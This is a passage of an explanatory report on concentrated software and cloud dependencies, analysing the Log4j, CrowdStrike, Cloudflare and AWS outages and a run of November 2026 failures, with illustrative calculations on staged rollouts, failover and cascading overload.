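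In October 2026, details leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms. Attackers were trying to exploit them before the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Cisco, Red Hat and other suppliers then had to check their own products, as suppliers had with Log4j (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Early reports left unclear how many organisations attackers had broken into (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). A faulty fix installed in a hurry can also stop a service that nobody has attacked, and some people blamed hurried patches for outages in November 2026.

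### Do more readers make shared code safer?

Defenders of shared components reply that more people inspect them than inspect any one company's private code, and that one repair serves everyone. The XZ case partly supports the first claim. Freund could trace a half-second delay to its source because he could examine every piece of software involved. Corbet credits both "a massive bit of luck" and a community with the skill and freedom to investigate odd behaviour.

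Log4j is a worse case for the defenders, because anyone could have read the flawed code during the eight years before Alibaba's engineer reported it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the problem in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one, and Log4j's popularity had not attracted enough people to inspect the code.

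AI may change that by making it easy to inspect even code that nobody wants to read. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that the surge in reports will level off within a few years, as happened with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks it. He is not sure, because programmers keep adding new flaws as they fix bugs and build features. If the reports level off, the most widely used components could be much safer than before 2026, although the years in between would be dangerous.

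The claim about repair is true of writing the fix, but every owner still has to find the component and install the new version, so Log4j took 16 days to correct but vulnerable copies may take a decade to clear out. Sometimes the fix doesn't reach the owners at all. Roi Nisimi, a researcher interviewed in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), looks for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from a released version.

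Still, if every company wrote its own version of Log4j, many would do it badly and few outsiders would check the result. The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for an individual company, but much weaker as an answer to the risk of many companies' systems failing at once.

Concentration has the practical advantage of narrowing down where help is needed. Paying for expert reviews and extra maintainers is manageable for 719 Python packages but not for 718,750. Tsakpinis and colleagues found that existing funding schemes vary widely in how well they match the packages that matter most.

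## One faulty file sent everywhere: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Many security companies install updates on their customers' computers themselves. This avoids delays like those with Log4j, but it can also spread a mistake as fast as a fix. This happened to CrowdStrike in July 2024 and to Cloudflare in November 2025. Both companies released new programs in stages, starting with a small group of users, but they sent small data files everywhere at once, and the mistakes were in those files.

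### A rule about a missing value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out data files with new rules for spotting attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon began to examine named pipes, which programs on the same Windows computer use to exchange messages. A definitions file listed 21 values that each rule could test, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for almost five months because the 21st entry in every rule was a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value.

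On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which set a specific condition on the 21st value. Falcon's list held only 20 values, so it read whatever came after them in memory and treated it as the address of a piece of text. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

Several layers of testing had missed the problem. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the rules that CrowdStrike released without trouble in March and April. Another program checked the July rules before release, but it compared them with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields. Nobody tried the new rules on a working copy of Falcon. More tests like the existing ones would have added very little, because they could have failed for the same reason.

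### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

When this error occurs in an ordinary program, the program closes and the user can reopen it. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the memory and hardware. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) says kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". A serious error there therefore stops the whole machine. Security companies accept the risk because a program in the kernel can monitor almost everything on the machine, start before malicious software does and resist an intruder's attempts to switch it off.

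The repair was much harder because Falcon loads early in Windows startup. Each time an affected computer restarted, Falcon read the bad file and crashed Windows again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal as 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were switched off during that time were not affected. The rest could recover on their own only if they downloaded the corrected file before crashing again, so CrowdStrike advised customers to plug in a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file, which could also require a recovery key if the machine was encrypted.

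Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing them all would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,000 years of work for one person. The real total is unknown, since some machines recovered unaided and others must have taken much longer. The day after the update, Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, according to SecurityWeek, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. The number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online had returned to more than 97 per cent of its usual level by 24 July, and to about 99 per cent by 29 July.

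The CrowdStrike failure is an example of the fourth step, in which repair depends on what has failed. CrowdStrike normally sends corrections over the internet to a running computer, and the affected computers could not keep running. But repairing them by hand required only staff, instructions and perhaps a USB stick, all of which were still available.

The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike held only 18.5 per cent of the market for this type of security software in mid-2023, according to figures in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*. Geer and colleagues' proposed limit of 50 per cent, if applied to security software, would not have affected CrowdStrike. Such a limit can stop a worm, but a supplier's update goes directly to every customer, however small the supplier's market share. Microsoft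 attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services.

### Flights, hospitals and emergency lines

The failure led to the cancellation of nearly 7,000 flights and disabled some American 911 systems, along with factories, courthouses and television stations, according to *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier (2024)). Delta alone cancelled about 5,000 flights, though the two counts may cover different days. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, stayed open but cancelled all non-urgent operations and appointments, and one doctor's practice went back to writing everything by hand (Advisory Board (2024)).

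*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, was the first systematic count of the effect on hospitals. It used an existing system that watched for ransomware attacks by checking every few hours whether hospitals' computers responded over the internet. On 19 July 2024 the system detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with data, or 34 per cent. One of its two methods tested the connections through which hospital groups share patient records. These normally failed about six times a day in total, but that day they failed 128 times.

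The researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 disrupted services was for. They judged that 239 affected patients directly, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 helped run the hospitals, such as those for staff rotas. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Most of the hospitals recovered within about six hours, but some had services down for more than 48 hours.

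The scans could detect that a service had stopped responding, but not why, though such a large jump on that day leaves little doubt about the main cause. The sample covered organisations that use one brand of patient-record software, so the 34 per cent figure may not hold for all American hospitals. The study also did not measure what happened to patients. Hospitals may have coped by using paper, which the scans could not detect, and a delayed test result may have harmed someone without anybody connecting it to the outage.

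The usual estimate of the cost, from a cyber insurer, is $5.4 billion in direct losses to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Just Security's *Our Lives Depend on Cloud* says total losses could be much higher. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *CrowdStrike Lessons* attributes nearly $3 billion of the $5.4 billion to health care and banking. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and most losses outside the United States, so the full cost may well have matched NotPetya's, though even that was far below the threshold for a global catastrophe.

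### Cloudflare's list that grew too long

Cloudflare's computers stand between websites and their visitors. They deliver pages from data centres in hundreds of cities and block attacks before these reach the websites' own servers. If Cloudflare's computers fail, visitors may see only an error page even though the website itself is working.

One Cloudflare service scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program. Its scoring model uses a list of about 60 traits, called features, which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the list. The change gave the query that builds the list access to a second set of tables. Because the query did not specify which set to use, it produced duplicate entries.

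The software that handles visitors' requests had room for 200 features. Its programmers had not provided for a longer list, so the software stopped with an error when one arrived. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled in size, but growth from about 60 features to more than 200 would mean it more than tripled.

Visitors began to see errors between 11:20 and 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both times). An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers took about two more hours to identify the file as the cause. They were introducing the database change gradually, so each rebuild of the file could produce a good list or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack.

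Cloudflare stopped sending out new lists at 14:24 and restored most traffic with an old one at 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. By this timeline, the main failure lasted about three hours and the whole incident nearly six. Cloudflare later put the main failure at two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match its earlier account.

The social network X and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were among the many customers affected, according to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage November 18, 2025* (2025). Employees at some companies could not log in to internal systems because those companies use Cloudflare to check identities. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every visitor to their websites received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn real people away.

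Customers also had trouble changing their settings during the outage, because they had to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard and the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had failed too. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard for another 50 minutes, a small cascading failure. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk for its own staff: engineers relied on the company's products to reach the systems they might need to repair, and only a handful of people could bypass those products in an emergency.

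Cloudflare recovered in hours, while CrowdStrike's customers needed days. Cloudflare owned the affected computers and could still reach them, so its engineers could replace one file centrally and restart the program. CrowdStrike withdrew its file sooner, but that did not repair computers that could no longer start.

### Sending an update to 1 per cent first

Both companies could have limited the damage with a staged rollout. Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines for one hour, then to 10 per cent for another hour, and then to the rest. If it had stopped during the first hour, at most 85,000 machines would have crashed. But CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the real file, and at that speed the second stage would have begun and up to 850,000 machines would have crashed. A staged rollout therefore works best if it stops automatically when machines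 stop responding. An automatic stop would also have helped Cloudflare while its engineers were looking for an attacker, because it does not require anyone to know the cause first.

A small first stage can miss rare faults, but missing them does little harm. If a fault affects one machine in 100,000, a first stage of 85,000 machines has about a 57 per cent chance of including at least one affected machine. The same fault would crash only about 85 of the full 8.5 million. Faults triggered only after a staged release ends are a bigger problem. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values had gone through CrowdStrike's staged release of new software in February, and passed because nothing yet triggered it.

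Releasing updates in stages also delays protection, and security companies are under pressure to act quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. If Cloudflare held each bot list for an hour, it would have built 12 newer ones before releasing the first more widely. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare rushed out a change while protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular programming framework. The change broke 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

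Some security updates are less urgent. CrowdStrike's July file was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm.

CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also corrected the number of values and added a check that prevents Falcon from reading past the end of the list. Cloudflare finished a larger programme of changes in spring 2026. It now releases most configuration changes gradually, and if a new file is unreadable, its software keeps using the last good one. Its engineers have backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April.

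Cloudflare's repair programme caused another outage on 20 February 2026, when the company was automating the removal of blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that a badly formed query returned every customer's address blocks instead of only those due for removal, and the new software began deleting them all, one after another. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have finished in a little over three hours. Full recovery took more than six hours, partly because staff had to restore about 300 blocks manually.

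Because a fault in any security company's kernel software can stop Windows, Microsoft now also requires companies in its security partner programme to release updates gradually, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A new tool lets Microsoft send repairs to computers that cannot start. The tool is on by default in home editions of Windows, but administrators have to turn it on in business editions, which CrowdStrike's customers mostly use. It could make an outage like the one in July 2024 much shorter. However, because it can alter millions of broken computers remotely, it is also a shared dependency and needs staged rollout itself.

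Microsoft is also helping security companies move their products out of the kernel, so that a crash would usually stop only the product. This work was at an early stage when CIO Dive reported on it, and could take years. Security software outside the kernel may be slower to block an attack and easier for an intruder to disable.

### Do markets reward brittleness?

Raghavan and Schneier blame market incentives for this kind of failure. A supplier earns more by embedding itself deeply in its customers' systems and keeping its costs low. Careful releases and spare systems cost money every year, but their benefit appears only when something goes wrong. Even then, other people bear most of the loss. The supplier's share price recovers, its lawsuits settle and insurance pays part of the bill. Customers have similar incentives, because they can see the price of an outside service more easily than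 its risks.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that by releasing updates carelessly, a supplier causes a $5.4 billion failure once in 20 years, an average loss of $270 million a year. If the supplier bears 5 per cent of this, its expected loss is $13.5 million a year. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and prevents the failure would save society a net $220 million a year on average, but the supplier would lose $36.5 million a year by adopting it. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The CrowdStrike outage shows the danger of depending on Big Tech overlords* (2024) proposes making software companies legally liable for more of the damage. Raghavan and Schneier would prefer rules that require companies to test how their systems fail, as Netflix does by deliberately breaking parts of its own service so that engineers learn to build around the failures.

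The CrowdStrike case only partly fits this argument. Raghavan and Schneier say that incremental release is much more expensive and can take months for complex software. Yet CrowdStrike already paid to release its programs in stages, and it extended the practice to its data files within 18 days of the failure. Cloudflare also staged its programs but not its configuration. Both companies seem to have left these files out at least as much because they underestimated the danger as because they wanted to avoid the expense. Weak incentives may still explain why nobody reconsidered that judgement earlier.

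Roslyn Layton replies on the website ProMarket that critics overlook the attacks that widely used security tools stop every day. Splitting the market among more suppliers might lead to more security failures, since criminals would adapt and each supplier could make its own mistakes. Layton also argues that the market was already correcting itself. CrowdStrike's shares lost a quarter of their value, and Delta hired a prominent lawyer to seek $500 million from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

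The damage from attacks gives the first point some support. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its normal systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs about $10 million. Security tools would have to prevent about 540 attacks of that size to offset the $5.4 billion. That seems plausible over several years for a supplier as large as CrowdStrike, but Layton gives no measurement.

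Even if the tools prevent more harm than they cause, one faulty update can disrupt many hospitals at once. The CrowdStrike failure affected hundreds in one morning, whereas an attack on one hospital leaves others nearby that can take its patients. Layton's argument is a good reason to keep using shared security tools, but it does not justify sending an update to every customer at once. Layton's article quotes a software tester who recommends incremental rollout.

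The claim that the market corrects itself is better supported for companies that have already suffered a failure than for others. CrowdStrike changed its practice within weeks of its outage. But 16 months after that widely reported outage, Cloudflare was still sending configuration files to its whole network within seconds, and it made staged rollout the priority only after two global outages of its own.

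## When a whole cloud region fails: Amazon in October 2025 and March 2026

A staged rollout limits how many machines a bad file can reach. Cloud providers also try to contain failures by separating their equipment geographically, so that losing one building, or even one city, does not stop a customer's service. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had two failures within five months that this separation did not contain, one caused by a software fault and the other by war.

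### How a region is meant to survive

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area. It is divided into availability zones, which are meant to fail independently of each other. According to *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*, by AWS (2024), every AWS region has at least three zones, each with its own generators, cooling and network links. AWS places the zones far enough apart, up to 60 miles, that one fire or flood should not reach two of them. It also updates them at different times.

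The zones are still close enough to exchange data within a few milliseconds, so a bank can keep identical records in two of them and confirm a payment only when both have stored it. Over much longer distances, this would slow every payment.

The customer also needs spare capacity. A company that needs 100 servers can rent 50 in each of three zones, 150 in all, and will still have 100 if one zone fails. If two fail, it has only 50. To survive the loss of any two zones, it would need 100 servers in each, 300 in all, so companies have a strong incentive to plan for losing only one.

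Regions are more separate than zones. According to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (All Things Distributed, 2018), Amazon considered running its regions as a single seamless network but kept them apart so that a fault in one would not affect the others. Data therefore stays in one region unless the customer arranges to copy it to another.

### An empty address record in Northern Virginia

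On 20 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region, although every building there was intact. DynamoDB is a database service that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. Programs look up its address in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically because the service runs on a large and changing set of machines.

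AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this automation emptied the record. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which machines should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in three different zones and write the plans into DNS. That night two of them clashed:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then met unusually long delays while writing it.
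2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor quickly wrote one of these and began deleting plans that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor finally wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and DynamoDB's main record lost all its addresses.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could correct, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS had installed three Enactors so that updates would continue if a zone failed, but having more than one also made the clash possible.

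AWS then switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the defect, which suggests that other regions had the same defect. The regions were in different places but ran the same software. A defect that depends on unlucky timing will rarely affect two regions on the same day, but one triggered by a particular date could affect them all.

### Twelve more hours after the repair

The record was empty for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

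| Time (UTC), 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:48 | The record empties and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 07:38 | Engineers identify the record as the cause |
| 08:15 | Temporary fixes bring important internal tools back |
| 09:25 | Engineers restore the record |
| 12:28 | New virtual servers begin to start again, with limits on requests |
| 17:36 | New servers connect to the network at normal speed |
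| 20:50 | The virtual server service recovers fully |
| 21:20 | The last of the main services recovers |

Most of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. Virtual servers already running kept working, but as leases expired, the physical machines became unavailable for new virtual servers.

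When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that each attempt expired before it could finish. Suppose the program can handle 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after 10 minutes. It can clear a queue of 1,000 in time, but with a queue of 5,000 it renews the first 1,000 and then reaches only attempts that have already expired. These rejoin the back of the queue, where they wait 40 minutes and expire again. The program keeps working but renews no more leases, even though the original fault has gone.

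AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, its engineers limited incoming work and restarted the management computers to empty their queues. That worked, but a second backlog had built up in the system that gives new servers their network settings, so servers now started without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested them too early, got inconsistent results and repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service. In some cases the checks triggered an automatic switch away from a whole zone, leaving too little capacity for the customer's traffic. Engineers recovered that capacity by turning off the automatic switching.

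This was a cascading failure. It is also some evidence for the fourth step, because engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could make further progress, although this took less than an hour and a half.

The failure affected most AWS services in the region, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal had problems for hours and that Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS gave no estimate of its customers' losses, so the cost is hard to compare with that of NotPetya or CrowdStrike.

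### Why customers in other regions had trouble

AWS runs the control planes of a few services, which handle changes to their settings, from a single region. AWS's *Global services* lists several of them in Northern Virginia, including those for IAM, which controls who may use which systems, and Route 53, its public DNS service. If that region fails, copies elsewhere can keep giving out existing Route 53 addresses and enforcing existing IAM permissions. But customers anywhere in the world may be unable to change an address or create a new permission, which they might want to do to work around the failure.

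Other links were accidental. For about an hour and a half in October, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift rely on Northern Virginia to check their identities. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that held account information sent it invalid responses. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for invalid responses.

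Analysts at theCUBE Research concluded that zones protect against physical failures but not against the failure of a control plane they all share. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), an outage in the same region about four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors.

### Drone strikes on two regions

The failure in the Gulf was physical, the kind that zones are meant to absorb. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited the centres' support for American military and intelligence networks. The Uptime Institute considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data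 centers*).

At one site in the Emirates, the strike started a fire, and the fire department cut off the mains power and the backup generators (The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*). AWS's status updates, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

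In Bahrain only one zone failed at first. Early on 2 March AWS advised customers there to use the region's other zones. By that evening it was suggesting that they copy their data out of the region, and the next day it strongly urged them to leave. The database company MongoDB rents AWS's machines to serve its own customers. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reports that by 26 March nobody could modify MongoDB databases in Bahrain, and that by 1 April the databases had stopped working. A customer that had moved from the failed zone to another one in Bahrain and stayed there would have lost service a second time.

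Some customers tried to move out of the region too late. In *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) Outage*, a post on AWS's help forum, one customer says it could still see its disks but could not back them up or copy them to another region.

In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the damaged Emirati zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what even services spread across several zones could withstand. So some customers may have lost data despite following the usual advice to keep copies in more than one zone. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) quotes an AWS statement that most customers had re-established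 their operations elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

The immediate disruption affected people who had never dealt with AWS. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery service, reported outages. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its digital services after 48 hours (The National's *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* (2026)). On 5 March the Central Bank of the UAE's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026) described the country's banks as working "without disruption", which may have been true that day but was not true of the whole week.

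This failure took far longer to repair than any of the earlier cases, but it is still weak evidence for the fourth step. AWS could not repair the data centres quickly because drones had wrecked them in a war zone, much as distance delayed the ship that repaired Tonga's cable. AWS engineers in other places still had working tools, and most customers could move their services elsewhere.

### Data that had to stay in the country

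Gulf governments require banks, public agencies and many of their contractors to keep certain data within national borders. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, argues that customers bound by these rules had to endure the outage because they could not legally restore their services abroad. Abuwasel calls this a "data localization trap" because the law keeps backups within range of the same attack, and transferring them abroad in an emergency may be illegal.

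Within about ten days of the strikes, however, the Emirates' central bank had given banks there short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). No other Gulf state had done the same by then. Permission after an attack helps only if the data still exists and someone can reach it. Regulators could avoid that problem by approving encrypted foreign backups in advance, although governments that fear foreign access to their records may refuse. It is unclear how much data was lost because of these laws.

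Abuwasel adds that such rules make an attack more likely, because they concentrate government and commercial data in a few local buildings. Ordinary companies' records are then stored in the same buildings as systems that an enemy wants to destroy.

### A second region

Keeping a copy in another region helped many customers. MongoDB expected customers with databases in several regions to notice little or nothing in March. In October, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

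The second region has to be far from the dangers that threaten the first. A company in Dubai that kept its backup in Bahrain would have had its data in two regions, but the same war damaged both. But a distant backup usually runs slightly behind the original, so a bank that switches to it suddenly may lose its latest transactions.

The cost depends mainly on how quickly the backup must take over. For a backup that takes over immediately, the company that rents 150 servers to survive the loss of a zone would need another 100 in a second region, which raises its server bill by two-thirds. It could instead store only its data there and rent servers in an emergency. This is far cheaper, but it works only if the provider can start new servers and other customers leaving the failed region have not taken them all. Amazon could not start new servers in Northern Virginia for much of 20 October. Justin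 Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that demand from AI has already made spare capacity scarce.

The switch itself can fail. If the main site is down with probability p, the backup is down independently with the same probability, and the switch fails with probability q, then the service is down with probability

p × [q + (1 − q)p]

With p = 0.001, a service without a backup is down for about 8.8 hours a year. A backup with a perfect switch reduces this to 32 seconds. If the switch fails one time in five, the service is down for about 1.8 hours, almost all of it because of switch failures. Reducing those failures to one in fifty cuts the total to 11 minutes, whereas a more reliable backup site would make hardly any difference.

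Regular practice is therefore very useful. AWS's *Global services* lists common mistakes in plans for switching regions, such as changing a Route 53 record or creating new permissions during the emergency. Both need a control plane in Northern Virginia. AWS thinks the second mistake is usually unintentional and may happen because the plan was never tested. It recommends setting everything up beforehand, including emergency accounts for when the normal login system fails. An older AWS post, *Designing for failures in the control plane*, reports that customers who operate across regions have achieved extremely high availability, but only with more investment in design and regular tests.

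### A second provider

A second provider also protects against faults that all of one provider's regions share, such as the defect in DynamoDB's automation. Christian suggests that a company with its main systems on AWS in the Middle East could keep emergency copies with Microsoft or Google in Europe. Geer's case for diversity applies to cloud providers too, as does Schneier's objection to running two operating systems. The company needs staff who understand both providers, and it has to avoid or rebuild anything that only one offers.

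Hidden dependencies can also cancel the benefit of keeping a copy with a second cloud provider. Employees may log in to both clouds through an identity service that runs on AWS. The company may need Amazon's Route 53 to send visitors to the other provider, or it may keep both copies of its website behind Cloudflare. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* describes the simplest case, in which the copy works but the application keeps sending requests to the failed region.

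The best test is probably to serve some real customers from each provider every day. This exposes hidden links before an emergency, but the company must run both systems permanently and keep their data consistent. That may be reasonable for a payment network or an ambulance service. Most shops would do better to keep a tested backup in another region and accept a few hours' interruption.

### Would private servers do better?

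InfoQ reported that some engineers discussed leaving the public cloud altogether after the October outage. But large providers may fail less often than the private servers they replaced. A company with one server room has no second site to switch to if that room fails, and few companies can match AWS's engineers.

Good data comparing the reliability of cloud services and private servers are hard to find. AWS publishes summaries only of failures with broad and significant effects (AWS), and private companies rarely publish theirs. Outage logs can also mislead. Pingoru lists the Bahrain failure as resolved after 50 days, although the region never recovered. As a rough benchmark, Northern Virginia was down for fourteen and a half hours in 2025, or 0.17 per cent of the year, ignoring AWS's smaller failures. A private server room would have to be down for less time than that to do better. Some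 are, but many small organisations would probably find it difficult.

Suppose the providers' defenders are right, and 1,000 companies with private servers are each down for 40 hours a year at unrelated times. On average, four or five of them are down at any moment. If they all move to one cloud region that fails for 15 hours a year, their combined downtime falls from 40,000 hours a year to 15,000, but all 1,000 are down at the same time. If the 1,000 are hospitals, that could be worse for patients despite the smaller total.

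Spreading customers across a provider's regions would keep most of the benefit and reduce the number that fail together. This can cost a new customer very little, since they would rent the same kind of server in a different place. It would not have helped with the functions that AWS runs only from Northern Virginia, which AWS itself would have to move or duplicate.

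## The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

The failures at CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and AWS each stopped many services at once because those services relied on that supplier. At least seven large organisations had technical failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, but nobody has found a supplier or component behind all of them. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) and Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) cover most of what the organisations said at the time.

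| November 2026 | Organisation | What stopped | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft | Email and many other Microsoft 365 services, for almost a day | A software defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flight departures across the United States | A flood of network messages during a router installation |
| Between 12 and 17 | Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software | The live systems of one group of customers | A problem in its disaster-recovery systems, which made live data inconsistent |
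| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions, for part of the day | A software bug in hardware on the bank's own premises |
| 16 | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
| By 17 | Apple | Services including the App Store and Apple Pay | An update that Apple did not describe |
| 16 or 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Some internal systems | Planned maintenance |

### A defect that appeared at peak time

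Microsoft 365, the package of email, calendars, documents and video meetings that many companies and governments use for office work, failed for users in 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day (365Fanatic, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). Some customers recovered sooner, including Redmond (2026), who describes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* getting email back after nearly 18 hours. A customer without email for the whole disruption was without it for 0.27 per cent of the year, compared with 0.17 per cent for AWS's Northern Virginia region in 2025.

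Microsoft (2026) published its final report on 20 November, replacing a preliminary one from five days earlier. Microsoft traces the failure to a latent Windows defect on the gateway servers of Exchange Online, its email service, which receive users' connections and pass them on to other systems. The defect affected only a configuration of Windows that Exchange Online used, not the standard version. Three conditions then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (the chat and meetings service) had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers would have coped with all three without the defect.

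According to the preliminary report, as described in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the defect arrived in July with an update that fixed an earlier problem. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. CrowdStrike's missing value had also passed through a staged rollout.

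Load tests had missed the defect too, because Microsoft ran them on older, weaker machines that were less prone to it. The defect caused lock contention. Programs often use locks to ensure that only one of them at a time can use something they share. If too many requests are waiting for the same lock, the server stops responding. Newer servers were probably more vulnerable because they process more requests at once, so more requests compete for each lock.

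The Teams traffic had moved because of a separate failure about 15 hours before the main outage. Teams could use either of two gateway systems, which Microsoft had deliberately made different. When Teams had trouble with one, it switched to the other, as Microsoft intended. Geer would recognise this as useful diversity, and it protected Teams for a while. But the second system was also the main gateway for Exchange Online, and the extra load helped bring both services down.

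### How moving traffic can topple the remaining servers

When a server stops responding, traffic management systems normally send its users to servers that still work. This is the right response when one server breaks, but if the server stopped because it was overloaded, the redirected traffic overloads the others too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gateway servers are each designed to handle 100 requests a second, but a defect makes any server freeze above 80. Ordinary demand is 6,000 requests a second, or 60 per server. Traffic from Teams adds 600 and the daily peak adds 400, while maintenance removes 14 servers. The other 86 must then handle 7,000 requests a second, or about 81 each, which is enough to freeze them.

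Removing any one of the conditions would prevent the failure. With all 100 servers working, each would handle 70 requests. Without Teams each would handle 74, and outside the peak 77. Without the defect, 81 would be comfortably below the designed limit. With all of them present, the busiest servers freeze first and the rest inherit their work:

| Servers still working | Requests per second for each |
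|---|---|
| 86 | 81 |
| 81 | 86 |
| 71 | 99 |
| 51 | 137 |
| 20 | 350 |

The defect starts the collapse, but by the fourth row the load exceeds even the designed limit, so servers without the defect would also fail.

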